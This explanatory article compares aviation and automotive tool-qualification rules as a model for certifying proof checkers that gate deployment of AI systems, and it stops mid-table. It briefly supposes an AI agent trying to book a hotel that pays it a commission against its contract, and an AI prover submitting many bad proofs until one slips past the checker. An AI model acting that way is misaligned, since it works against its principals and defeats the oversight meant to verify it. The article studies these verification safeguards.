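# Tool qualification in DO-330, ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 as a model for certifying AI proof checkers

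## What tool qualification and proof checking are

Tool qualification is the process that justifies relying on a software tool's output without verifying that output separately. Engineers who build aircraft, cars and industrial plant use software tools to write and test their programs. Those tools have faults like any other software, so the safety standards in these industries specify when a project may trust a tool and what evidence it must have to do so. Proof checking comes from mathematical logic. A proof checker is a program that reads a finished proof, tests each step against fixed rules, and accepts or rejects the whole proof.

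Tool qualification and proof checking are both relevant to a family of AI safety proposals under which a powerful AI system could run only if a machine-checked proof showed that it meets a safety specification. Such a rule would depend heavily on the program that checks the proof, and someone would have to explain why that program deserves trust.

### Why regulators ask about tools

A tool can introduce an error into a product, as when a code generator turns a correct diagram into wrong source code. It can also miss an existing error, as when a faulty analyser passes a program it should flag. The Forum for Aeronautical Software is a user group of the bodies that publish the aviation software standards. Its informational paper *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) describes qualification as only a check against these two failures.

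Neither failure matters much if someone would catch the error anyway. Typical aerospace projects do not qualify their compilers, the Forum notes, because engineers test the compiled program afterwards. This is so even though a compiler, which turns source code into processor instructions, could ruin a flight-control system. Under the wording of DO-330, the aviation document on tools, a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates an activity that the standard requires and nobody verifies its output. Lawford, in *Tools, Evidence, Arguments & Standards*, compares this with the matching clause of ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, which is almost the same. It applies when a required activity relies on the tool working correctly and no one examines or verifies the relevant output.

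The wording is open to argument. Suppose two independent tools analyse the same model and a project accepts the result only when they agree. Lawford reads both texts literally and finds that neither tool seems to need qualification, though he is unsure about IEC 61508, the general industrial standard. Cofer (2015), at the avionics company Rockwell Collins, asked the same question in *Are You Qualified For This Position?* and answered "Probably".

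Certification is a different thing from qualification. It is an authority's legal recognition that a product meets its requirements, and it applies to the aircraft or its design. What a qualified tool earns is certification credit, meaning that the authority accepts the tool's result as satisfying some verification duty. Cofer stresses that an authority grants this credit only within a project that needs its approval. A vendor can sell a package of qualification evidence, but each user still has to establish that it fits the setting in which the tool will run. (The vocabulary is not uniform: the Forum warns that IEC 61508 uses "qualification" for a level of quality that a tool must reach before use.)

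In *AC 20-115D* (2017), the US FAA tells applicants to satisfy every objective for their software's level, including those in DO-330 where it applies. The European authority, EASA, recognises the same documents in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. A qualified tool need not be perfect, but it should give at least as much confidence as the process it replaces, such as human review or a test campaign.

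How much evidence a project must produce depends partly on the harm that the finished software could do. Each industry grades that harm by an integrity level:

- Aviation software runs from Level A, where failure could be catastrophic, down to Level D, where it would be a minor matter. (Level E, for no effect at all, sits below the scale.)
- Car software runs from ASIL A to ASIL D, and here D is the most critical grade.
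- Industrial software runs from SIL 1 to SIL 4, with 4 the most critical.

The standards also grade the tools. DO-330 uses five qualification levels, ISO 26262 uses tool confidence levels, and IEC 61508 uses tool classes.

### A proof and its checker

Here is a proof of five lines about a vehicle's controller.

1. An obstacle lies within stopping distance. (Premise)
2. If an obstacle lies within stopping distance, the controller commands braking. (Premise)
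3. If the controller commands braking, it does not command acceleration. (Premise)
4. The controller commands braking. (From lines 1 and 2)
5. The controller does not command acceleration. (From lines 4 and 3)

Lines 4 and 5 both use the same rule, modus ponens: from "A" and "if A then B", conclude "B". The prover is the person, search program or AI model that found these lines. A proof certificate is a file that records the lines, with the rule and the earlier lines behind each step. To test line 4, a proof checker looks up lines 1 and 2 and confirms that line 2 has the form "if A then B", that its A matches line 1 symbol for symbol, and that its B matches line 4. The checker only compares symbols, so it needs no information about brakes. Large proofs usually come from a proof assistant, a program such as Lean that helps its user build them and automates much of the work. In a proof assistant,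 a small component called the kernel checks every proof.

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the conclusion of an accepted proof to be reliable. It includes the checker, the compiler or interpreter used to run it, the processor, and the proof's premises. Line 2, for example, is a premise about what the controller's code does. If it is wrong, the proof is still valid, but its conclusion may be false.

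Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) point out in *Provably safe systems* that the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with the length allowed, whereas the checker for Metamath, a long-standing library of formal mathematics, takes time proportional to the proof's length and fits in 300 lines of Python. Nobody has to trust the prover, even if it is an AI model that guesses badly, because the checker tests every guess. The requirement that a small, simple program can check the proofs is called the de Bruijn criterion, after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who built one of the earliest proof-checking systems. People can then read the checker even when they could never read the proof. But the 300 lines of Python also depend on a Python interpreter, which is far larger.

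A rejection is less informative than an acceptance, because it shows only that this candidate is not a proof and leaves open whether the claim is true. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, trace the limit on what can be proved to Turing's theorem on the halting problem. The claim that a program has no exploit covers every input and every step, so only a proof can establish it, not a finite list of passed tests. But Turing's theorem implies that whatever fixed proof system a regulator adopted, some safe programs would have no proof in it, and a better AI prover would not change that.

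### Sound methods and sound programs

A method is sound if it never leads to the acceptance of a false claim. Modus ponens is sound, but a program that implements it may contain an error that makes the program unsound. If the programmer forgot the comparison, described above, between line 1 and the "A" part of line 2, the checker would accept "the controller does not command acceleration" from "the doors are shut" and "if the controller commands braking, it does not command acceleration". This is a false acceptance, an approval of a proof whose conclusion does not follow.

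Aviation practice treats the soundness of a method separately from the soundness of the tool that implements it. DO-333, the supplement on formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving properties of software), requires an applicant to give evidence that the underlying method is sound. According to Cofer, this evidence is typically peer-reviewed academic papers, and the tool's soundness is left to tool qualification. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools* (2015), the record of a seminar that Cofer helped to organise, observes that a method can be sound for one type of problem and unsound for another.

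The same seminar's organisers warned against holding formal tools to a higher standard than other tools, because costly qualification would discourage engineers from using software that finds real errors. This is good advice where tests and reviews back up the tool, but less obviously so where an accepted proof is the only check before a system is released.

### Proposals to make a proof a condition of deployment

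The idea comes from proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in the 1990s. A program comes with a proof of its safety, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro would make this a legal requirement. They compare their scheme to drug approval, in which a company must satisfy a regulator's experts before it may sell a drug, except that enforcement would be automatic. Every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to ensure that it runs only code that has a proof of compliance. People would control the specification, with AI assistance, and "AI is allowed to write the code and proof, but not the proof-checker."

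They argue that this is the only path to control because a computer has finitely many states, so any safety property that has no proof can be violated, and a sufficiently capable adversary may well find out how. This does not contradict Kang and Kim, since Turing's theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory, while a finite machine can in principle be checked exhaustively. But the argument does not bound the length of the proof, and a regulator cannot use a proof that is too long to store.

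*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader scheme with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The certificate might be a full proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. Above some threshold of risk or capability, the developer would have to supply the guarantee.

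An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, that they at least write theirs down, and that the guarantee can account for the model's unreliability. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a vehicle that makes ten decisions a second, with ε at one in a million, an hour's driving takes 36,000 steps and the guaranteed probability is about 96.5 per cent. That is far too low for anything that carries passengers, so the reply works only if the model's error rate is much lower.

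The idea has lost ground as a legal requirement. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, partly to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verifying "gatekeeper". In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judges timely international consensus on a gatekeeper less likely than before. She reports moving £18 million from fine-tuning specialised AI models to verification tools. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, had justified the move in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) by saying that general frontier models were improving so fast that he expected many of the needed abilities to arrive without dedicated funding. The work continues, and ARIA invites proposals every quarter on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, with a current cut-off of 31 October 2026.

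*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) turns from public law to private agreements. It describes a system in which an AI agent must attach a proof to every action it requests, showing that the action complies with a contract its principals have signed. In the paper's example, a travel agent's AI tries to book a hotel that pays it a commission but lacks the rating the contract requires. The statement the AI would have to prove is false, so no proof passes the check and the booking does not happen. The parties do not need to trust the agent, but they must trust a small proof checker, the software around it, and the descriptions of what each action does in the world.

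The main doubt is whether useful safety proofs for general AI are possible. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel is unconvinced that "provably safe" general AI is feasible, because a proof would rest on our current understanding of physics, which may change, and might cover only designs that are impractical to run. Roman Yampolskiy, who quotes him in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), holds that even if someone could build a safe system, proving it safe would be impossible.

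### A braking controller for a shuttle

A braking controller is far smaller than a general AI, and engineers routinely write formal specifications for controllers. Suppose an AI model writes the braking controller for an automated passenger shuttle, along with a proof that the controller never commands acceleration when an obstacle is within stopping distance. The proof is too long for anyone to read, but a proof checker accepts it, and the operator puts the shuttle on the road on that basis.

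Several things could still be wrong.

The checker may have a fault like the missing comparison above, in which case the proof may establish nothing.

The specification may be too weak. This one forbids acceleration but does not require braking, so a controller that lets the shuttle coast into a pedestrian satisfies it.

The model of the vehicle may be inaccurate. Suppose it assumes a half-second delay and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, so that the shuttle needs 12 metres to stop from 6 metres per second. If wet leaves cut the deceleration to 1.5, it needs 15 metres. With an obstacle 13 metres ahead, the controller could accelerate without violating any condition in the proof, even though the shuttle could not stop in time.

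The running code may not match the controller described in the proof. The proof may treat speed as an exact real number where the processor rounds it, the compiler may introduce an error, or a technician may install a later version of the controller than the one in the proof. Ammann raises the general concern that anyone who did not carry out the verification needs a good reason to believe that the proof applies to the system in front of them.

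Tool qualification applies to the checker and the translation because in both, a program does work that engineers would otherwise have to do or verify themselves. The specification is a claim about what people want, and the vehicle model is a claim about how a shuttle behaves on a road. Engineers test those claims by reviewing requirements and running trials. A qualified checker doesn't test them, so it would still accept the coasting controller.

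## Aviation: DO-330 and its five qualification levels

In aviation, two documents set out how much evidence an authority would want before it let a tool, such as a proof checker, replace human verification. DO-178C, the main document on airborne software, gives the rule for deciding whether a tool needs qualification and at which level. DO-330 gives the objectives the tool must meet at that level. Both date from December 2011, and in Europe they are numbered ED-12C and ED-215 respectively.

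Their official standing still rests on the FAA's circular AC 20-115D, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), which the FAA lists as active, and on EASA's matching AMC 20-115D. Neither is compulsory, and an applicant may propose another method. In Europe, that method must ensure an equivalent level of software safety, and EASA must approve it. In a June status report, the FAA (2026) lists AC 20-115E, the successor to its circular, as a planned document tied to DO-395, an unfinished supplement on commercial off-the-shelf and open-source software. In an earlier report, the FAA (2025) described AC 20-115E only as a potential revision.

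### Three criteria and five levels

Section 12.2 of DO-178C sorts tools by what a fault in them could do to the finished software. The consultant Frédéric Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, gives the criteria as follows:

- Criterion 1 covers a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software, so that a fault in the tool could insert an error. The usual example is an autocode generator, which turns a design model into source code.
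- Criterion 2 covers a tool that automates verification, and so could miss an error, where the project also uses the tool's result to justify dropping or reducing some other activity. That activity may be another kind of verification, or a development step that could affect the airborne software.
- Criterion 3 covers any other tool that could miss an error within its intended use.

The criterion and the integrity level of the software together fix the tool qualification level (TQL):

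| Criterion | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (could insert an error) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2 (could miss an error, and replaces another activity) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3 (could miss an error) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A code generator's qualification level rises step by step with the level of the software it produces, because a fault in the generator can end up in the aircraft. A tool that only verifies cannot introduce errors into the software, so it never needs a level stricter than TQL-4. A code generator for Level D software, whose failure would have minor effects, also needs TQL-4.

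Criteria 2 and 3 differ only in the certification credit that the project claims, so the same program can fall under either. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, gives the example of a program that checks source code against a coding standard. Criterion 3 applies if the project claims credit only for the objective "source code conforms to standards". A proof tool run on the source code falls under criterion 2 if the team omits some of the tests because the proof succeeded. The tool works the same way whether or not the team omits those tests, but the team has used its result to justify skipping an activity that the tool did not perform.

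The treatment is stricter because DO-178C relies on successive checks. An error that gets past a reviewer may still make a test fail. A team that drops tests because of a proof removes one of these checks, assuming the proof tool is thorough enough to make it redundant, so DO-178C requires more evidence about the tool. This extra requirement applies only to software at Levels A and B. The previous edition, DO-178B, put both uses into a single class of verification tools. The FAA therefore expects applicants to requalify a verification tool that qualified under the old rules if its use now calls for TQL-4.

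Some projects cannot get the evidence for TQL-4, usually because the tool's vendor will not supply it. Pothon describes several options. The project can claim less credit and qualify the tool at TQL-5, or it can produce the missing data itself. It can also build up a service history by starting at TQL-5 with all its tests in place, recording that certain tests never find anything, and later using that record to justify dropping them. Service history looks weak for a checker of AI-written proofs, because years of experience with proofs by human engineers would be poor evidence of how the checker behaves when an AI model submits thousands of variants of an invalid proof.

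### What TQL-5 requires

At TQL-5 the tool's user can do all the work, without any data from the vendor. The central document is the statement of tool operational requirements, which sets down what the tool must do for its user. In Pothon's account of the objectives, the user

1. establishes that the tool needs qualification, and at which level;
2. writes the operational requirements;
3. installs the tool in the environment where it will run;
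4. verifies the requirements themselves;
5. tests the tool against them;
6. reviews whether the requirements are complete and relevant enough for the credit claimed;
7. tests whether the installed tool meets the needs of the project, including any needs that nobody wrote down.

For a proof checker, one operational requirement might read: "The checker shall reject a modus ponens step if the first cited line differs from the 'if' part of the second." To test it, engineers would write a short proof with that defect and confirm that the checker rejects it. The test would expose the missing comparison that let a checker get from "the doors are shut" to a conclusion about acceleration. But if the requirements covered only valid steps ("The checker shall accept a correct modus ponens step"), the faulty checker would pass every test based on them. Catching the fault would then depend on someone noticing,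 in the review under objective 6, that the requirements don't cover rejection.

The user must also identify and archive the exact version of the tool, hold a review to confirm that the work followed the plan, and analyse the tool's known problems for any effect on the operational requirements. Pothon concedes that this analysis may be difficult without the vendor's help. The committee still wanted it because a known problem might reduce the credit the project can claim.

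TQL-5 requires less paperwork than the other levels. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020), a TQL-5 tool needs no qualification plan of its own. The applicant's plan for the airborne software must still include an overview of the tool and its interfaces, a list of the qualification data, the division of responsibilities, and special considerations, including the means of ensuring that the tool is deterministic. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1008 Inconsistency between Tool Qualification Assurance objectives and Tool Planning process objectives* (2018) adds that quality assurance still applies at TQL-5. It must confirm that the team described its processes for writing the requirements and testing the tool, and that it followed them consistently.

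The committee meant TQL-5 to be no harder to meet than the old rule for verification tools, which required a tool to comply with its operational requirements "under normal operational conditions". That is reasonable for most tools, because an engineer running a code analyser, for example, is not trying to make it fail. For a proof checker, the main concern is abnormal input, such as a certificate that refers to a line that does not exist, or one so deeply nested that the checker runs out of memory halfway through.

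### What TQL-4 to TQL-1 add

At TQL-1 to TQL-4, the project also needs evidence about how the developer built the tool. Cofer says a tool at these levels must satisfy essentially the same objectives as the safety-critical software itself. He counts 71 objectives for Level A code in DO-178C.

TQL-4 mainly adds a second, fuller set of requirements. The operational requirements need to describe only the functions the user relies on, but the developer's tool requirements must describe every function in the tool, and the developer must verify that the tool complies with them. For example, a proof checker might have a debugging switch that makes it accept unfinished proofs. At TQL-5, nobody has to document the switch, because no user asked for it. At TQL-4, the tool requirements must include it. Because it doesn't trace to any operational requirement, someone must also analyse whether it could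 interfere with the functions users rely on.

TQL-4 also requires more detail about the tool's architecture, along with plans for its development and verification. Under DO-330, the developer is also responsible for robustness. The developer identifies how the tool can fail, specifies how it must respond to each failure, and derives tests from those specifications. Pothon says the purpose is to prevent wrong outputs. The developer would address the malformed certificate as part of this robustness work.

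At TQL-1 and TQL-2, the strictest levels, DO-330 also covers external components, such as the routines a tool calls to manage files or allocate memory. Reviewers check that the design identifies these components and their interfaces correctly. TQL-1 alone also requires tests of every function of these components that the tool uses. A proof checker has few such components, but it still needs a way to read its certificate. If the file routine silently dropped the end of a long file, the checker might approve a different proof from the one the prover submitted.

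The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1009 Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017) confirms that a tool used to develop or verify a TQL-1 to TQL-4 tool must itself be qualified if it replaces an activity that DO-330 requires and nobody verifies its output. The supporting tool needs the same level as the tool under construction if it could introduce an error, and TQL-5 if it could only miss one. For example, if engineers generated the source code of a TQL-4 proof checker from a mathematical description without verifying the result, the generator would need TQL-4. A program that they used to analyse the checker's code would need TQL-5. DO-330 has no such requirement for tools used to develop or verify a TQL-5 tool, so the chain of qualification ends there.

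A second, independently written checker could also help to qualify the first by supplying the expected verdicts for thousands of test proofs, so that engineers would not have to work out each one by hand. Pothon suggests TQL-5 for a tool in this supporting role, and thinks an authority might in some cases accept it without qualification.

### Reuse and cost

An authority grants certification credit only within a project, so a tool for sale is at most "qualifiable". *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, a guide from AdaCore, which makes programming and proof tools, recommends this term. A vendor cannot meet all of DO-330's objectives in advance because some concern the user's own environment and needs.

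Projects can still reuse much of the evidence. For a commercial tool, DO-330 lets the developer write its own version of the operational requirements and test the tool against it, while the user adds the project's particular needs and limits and carries out the validation. According to Pothon, a later project can reuse a qualification outright if it uses the same version of the tool, at the same or a lower level, with no change in the operational requirements or the environment. If only the environment changes, such as when the team buys new workstations, the user can handle the change alone by repeating some of the analysis. If the tool itself changes, someone must work out which parts need verification again. A proof checker with monthly releases would therefore require this work regularly, while one with a small, frozen rule set would require very little.

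Pothon and Cofer describe the qualification effort only in words, without cost figures. Pothon calls the effort for a code generator significant and comparable to that for the airborne software itself. The main difficulty in moving from TQL-5 to TQL-4 is obtaining the required development records, which a vendor may not have kept or may not want to share.

### Formal methods under DO-333

According to AdaCore's summary of DO-333, the formal methods supplement, a formal method consists of a formal model and a formal analysis. The model must have a mathematically defined syntax and meaning, and source code in a suitable language can serve as the model. The analysis method must be sound, while the program that carries it out is addressed separately through tool qualification.

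For the shuttle's proof, the soundness of the method is easy to show, since logicians have long studied modus ponens and related rules. Nearly all the doubt is about the program. At TQL-5, tests against the operational requirements settle that doubt.

Many researchers in formal methods assume that an authority would want far more than this. Cofer illustrated the gap in 2015 with two bars, a high one for the assurance that researchers imagine and a much lower one for what verification tools need. Like the other organisers of the Dagstuhl seminar, he did not want to raise the lower bar, but he also saw a mismatch in the kind of evidence. A researcher might offer a machine-checked proof of a checker's code to show that the checker is sound, but no TQL-5 objective calls for such a proof.

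At the four higher levels, TQL-1 to TQL-4, the FAA allows an applicant to use formal methods in developing a tool, provided that the tool qualification plan explains which objectives this affects and how the project will satisfy them. A proof about the checker could therefore count towards the checker's own qualification. DO-330 does not provide for this, because it was written to be independent of aviation and so could not refer to aviation supplements. Cofer suggested a future version of DO-330 adapted to formal methods.

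DO-333 also allows formal analysis to replace nearly all of the testing used to verify the executable code. The tests that show the code is compatible with the target computer must still run on the real hardware. AdaCore notes that experience with this is limited and that the compiler poses a particular difficulty. A proof about source code carries over to the executable code only if the compiler preserves the proved property. One remedy is to run the integration tests twice, once with the proved conditions compiled in as run-time checks and once without them, and confirm that the results agree. This raises confidence in the compiler, but only for the cases that the tests cover.

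### Using a qualified tool to check an unqualified one

The arrangement behind most proposals for AI-written proofs, in which an untrusted prover submits its work to a trusted checker, has a counterpart in aviation. An appendix to DO-330 contains an answer to a frequently asked question, numbered D.7, about using a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one. If the qualified tool really verifies everything that needs verifying, the other tool needs no qualification. Pothon lists four matters that the answer tells a project to consider:

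- whether the qualified tool covers all the verification objectives that apply to the other tool's output;
- whether the qualified tool has the right configuration and setup;
- whether a single error could affect both tools;
- whether the unqualified tool could interfere with the qualified one.

Cofer pointed out that a company could save a lot by qualifying a code verifier at TQL-5 instead of a code generator at TQL-1. He sketched the same approach for proof tools, with a small proof checker checking the results of a large model checker. A later trial with the model checker Kind 2 put this idea into practice.

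Pothon works the case through in detail. Take a company that needs source code for Level A software. It builds two code generators separately. The first produces the code that will fly. The second takes the same design model and produces another version, which serves only as the expected answer. A checker then compares the two versions. Pothon treats the second generator and the checker as one tool, since neither of them verifies anything by itself. The levels then come out as follows:

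| Software level | A single generator whose output nobody verifies | With a comparison: the generator whose code flies | With a comparison: the second generator and checker together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | no qualification | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | no qualification | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | no qualification | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | no qualification | TQL-5 |

The entries in the last column hold only if the company limits its claim to certain objectives for verifying source code. DO-178C requires source code to comply with its detailed requirements and architecture, be verifiable, follow the coding standard, trace back to its requirements, and be accurate and consistent. Comparing two versions of a program is not enough even for these objectives, because the versions can match and both violate the coding standard. Comparing source code also cannot show the program's worst-case execution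 time or stack usage. The checker's operational requirements therefore have to name every error it must detect, and Pothon thinks they may be harder to write than those for a code generator.

If the generator is unqualified, the company also gets no credit against the tests of the airborne software, however good the checker is, and must still run them. A qualified generator can earn credit against some of these tests because its qualification already included equivalent ones. Pothon concludes that the benefits of dissimilar tools are generally very low. He reports success mainly with tools that produce configuration files and databases, where engineers can define the correct output exactly, even when it is huge.

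Proof certificates belong in the same category as configuration files, because the rules of the logic define exactly what a valid proof looks like, whatever its length. Pothon's main obstacle, the difficulty of stating what the checker must detect, is therefore much smaller for a proof checker than for a program that verifies source code. The difficulty remains in full for everything outside the proof, including the translation of the controller's code into logic.

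Independence needs its own evidence. The D.7 answer accepts separate development by different people and also mentions dissimilar technical approaches, such as solving an equation by one method and checking the solution by another. In Pothon's reading, the tools may not share libraries, and even a common programming language is a concern because a fault in the shared compiler could produce the same error in both. An AI prover and a proof checker work in very different ways, so the technical condition looks easy to meet. It would be harder to meet if an AI model had also written the checker, which Tegmark and Omohundro would forbid. The condition on interference would rule out giving the AI model write access to the checker's files.

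Pothon extends the argument to verification tools. He suggests that a Level A or B software project that relies on proof to drop some tests might use two dissimilar proof tools at TQL-5 instead of one at TQL-4. But he rejects the idea, which Lawford found in a literal reading of the rules, that two unqualified tools might check each other. He argues that unqualified tools earn no credit however many are used, since "n x 0 = 0 for any n". He admits, though, that projects have won acceptance for pairs of unqualified tools in simple jobs such as comparing two files.

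All of this is one consultant's opinion. When the Forum for Aeronautical Software discussed dissimilar tools, its members could not agree. They decided the topic was outside the group's scope, and the proposal for a paper was withdrawn. The answers in DO-330's appendix are not binding guidance either. A company that wants to rely on such a scheme has to persuade its authority case by case, and Pothon advises it to submit its reasoning as early as possible.

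### The braking controller at Level A

Suppose an aviation authority graded the shuttle's controller Level A because a failure to brake could kill everyone aboard. The grade of each tool would then depend on what the project relies on it to do.

If the operator relied on the AI model alone and nobody verified its code, the model would be a criterion 1 tool and need TQL-1. It is hard to see how it could qualify, because nobody has a complete set of translation rules for a language model. According to Pothon, confidence in a code generator comes from such rules, which reviewers verify and testers then exercise.

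The model needs no qualification for the property that the proof covers, because the proof checker verifies that part of its work. If the project keeps all its tests and reviews, and claims credit only for showing that the controller satisfies this one requirement, the checker falls under criterion 3 and needs TQL-5. The controller must still follow its coding standard, respond in time and fit in memory, and a proof that it never accelerates towards an obstacle does not show any of this. The program that translates the controller's code into the logical statement of the proof also needs TQL-5, unless someone verifies the translation.

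If the project drops tests because the proof succeeded, the checker moves to criterion 2 and TQL-4. The project can do this despite Pothon's rule that an unqualified generator does not justify reduced testing, because the justification comes from the proof under DO-333, just as it would if a person had written the controller. TQL-4 is the highest level the checker can receive under DO-178C, whatever else the project drops.

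Aviation sets this ceiling for two reasons. A false acceptance does harm only if the controller is also wrong, and the tests on the target hardware always remain, so an aircraft never depends on a proof checker alone.

Both reasons weaken when the checker is the only safeguard. Suppose the AI model writes a defective controller one time in 100, and the checker wrongly accepts one in 1,000 of the bad proofs it receives. With one attempt per controller, a defective controller gets through once in 100,000 cases. But a prover does not stop after one attempt. If it submits 1,000 different bad proofs for a defective controller, and each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A defective controller then gets through about once in 160 cases, compared with once in 100 without a checker, even though the checker's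 error rate per proof has not changed.

An appendix to DO-330 allows a tool's level to be lowered. It tells applicants to consider the significance of the credit claimed and the likelihood that other activities would have detected the same errors. ISO 26262 includes the chance of detection in its ordinary grading. By the same reasoning, a checker should receive a higher level if no other activity would detect its errors, though the aviation table has no entry for that case.

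DO-330 is independent of any industry, and an industry that adopts it must define its own criteria and decide which level each one calls for. A regulator of AI systems could therefore replace the aviation table and assign TQL-1 to any checker whose approval is the last step before release, without changing DO-330's objectives. The developer would then have to account for every function of the checker, test its response to malformed proofs and exercise the external routines it calls. In 2015 Cofer still described qualifying development tools at these levels as difficult. A checker of a few hundred lines would be far easier to qualify than a code generator, provided its language does not require a large interpreter.

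## Road vehicles: ISO 26262 and its tool confidence levels

ISO 26262 is the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Under it, a verification tool's grade depends on the chance that something else in the project would catch the tool's errors, whereas in aviation it depends on the level of the software and the credit that the project claims. The same proof checker can therefore need no qualification in one car project and the most demanding kind in another.

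ISO 26262's rules on software tools are in Clause 11 of Part 8, "Confidence in the use of software tools". The edition in force, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO, 2018), adapts IEC 61508 to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. Clause 11 applies under nearly the same conditions as DO-330. According to *Software Tool Qualification According to ISO 26262* (Conrad, Sandmann and Munier, 2011), verifying a tool's output exempts the tool only if the verification covers all of the relevant output. Partial verification doesn't exempt the tool, but it counts towards the tool's confidence level.

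### From use case to confidence level

Under Clause 11, the user plans how to use a tool, evaluates it by analysis and, if the evaluation shows that this is necessary, qualifies it. Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch, in *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, note that the standard specifies what an evaluation report must contain but leaves the procedure largely open. The three work at Validas, a Munich company that evaluates tools, and their procedure starts with a list of every tool in the project, including small helper programs. They then interview the users and write down each tool's use cases: who uses it, when, how and for what purpose.

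The next step is to set the tool impact (TI) of each use case. A use case is TI1 if a failure of the tool could neither put a safety-related fault into the product nor leave such a fault undetected. Otherwise it is TI2.

For each TI2 use case, the engineers list the ways the tool could fail and look for something in the project that would reveal or prevent each failure. The tool error detection level (TD) expresses how far they can count on that. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 medium confidence, and TD3 covers every other case. Together, TI and TD fix the tool confidence level (TCL), according to a table that Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification* reproduces:

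| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

Wildmoser and his co-authors illustrate the procedure with a team that uses the compression program Zip to pack its software for release. Zip is TI2 because it could corrupt a file that ends up in the product. The team therefore unpacks the archive and uses another program, Diff, to compare the result with the original files. Diff would find corrupted contents but not corrupted file properties, so the team also compares directory listings.

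When several checks could catch the same failure, the most effective one determines that failure's TD. The failure with the worst TD then determines the grade for the use case, and the worst use case determines the grade for the tool. If the team stopped comparing directory listings and had no other way to notice corrupted properties, Zip would go from TCL1 to TCL3, however well Diff worked.

Reactive Systems graded its own product, Reactis, in this way. Reactis tests control software and can check whether the software ever violates a stated requirement, which makes it a fair parallel to a proof checker. The company grades a false report of a violation TI2 and TD1, which gives TCL1, and a missed violation TI2 and TD3, which gives TCL3. The difference makes sense because an engineer will investigate an alarm but has no reason to investigate a clean result. The company concludes that Reactis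 needs TCL3 for most use cases.

The same analysis covers user mistakes. A user might switch off the detection of numerical overflows for one experiment and forget to switch it back on. Reactis cannot detect that this was unintended, but it prints the settings in its test reports, and the company grades this mistake TCL2. A proof checker with a debugging switch for unfinished proofs would need a similar safeguard, such as a line in every verdict stating whether the switch was on.

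### Why TCL1 is the least demanding level

TCL1 tools need no qualification and TCL3 tools need the most so, despite the name, a higher "tool confidence level" does not mean that a tool has earned more confidence.

Vendors' explanations can add to the confusion. Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* describes TCL1 as a high level of confidence and TCL3 as a low one. An article in Semiconductor Engineering calls TCL1 the lowest level of confidence a project can require, and cites Mirko Conrad, formerly of the software company MathWorks, for the same reading. The two descriptions are compatible if they refer to different kinds of confidence. Siemens seems to mean confidence that a tool error will not reach the product, while the article means the confidence required in the tool itself. When other checks are good, a project can be confident in the result while knowing very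 little about the tool.

A badly written compression program is therefore TCL1 if a complete comparison of the files follows it, and a carefully written proof checker is TCL3 if nothing checks its results. Siemens points out that it makes no sense for a vendor to advertise that its product has "achieved" TCL2, because the level describes how a project uses the tool, not how good the tool is. Reactive Systems says TCL1 means that the tool has no impact on product quality. That is true of a TI1 tool, but Zip can affect product quality and is TCL1 only because Diff and the directory listings would expose its errors.

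The article in Semiconductor Engineering also objects to calling TD3 "low" confidence in detection. TD3 applies when nobody has argued for TD1 or TD2. A team can always choose it without giving reasons, but doing so means more qualification work. A claim of TD1 needs strong arguments and evidence, which are seldom available when a tool is considered on its own.

### Four ways to qualify a tool

For tools at TCL2 and TCL3, the standard lists four methods of qualification:

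- *Increased confidence from use.* The user relies on a documented history of the tool in similar projects.
- *Evaluation of the tool development process.* An assessor compares the way the vendor develops the tool with a suitable national or international standard.
- *Validation of the software tool.* The user or the vendor tests the tool for its intended uses. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* describes the aim as evidence that the errors identified in the evaluation either do not occur or will be detected.
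- *Development in accordance with a safety standard.* The vendor builds the tool itself under a standard such as ISO 26262 or IEC 61508.

How strongly the standard recommends each method depends on the ASIL, the integrity level of the vehicle software. The table follows the arrangement in TASKING's *ISO 26262 Support Program*, which separates TCL2 from TCL3 only at ASIL C, and adds one change that Siemens reports for the 2018 edition:

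| Method | ASIL A and B | ASIL C, TCL2 | ASIL C, TCL3 | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
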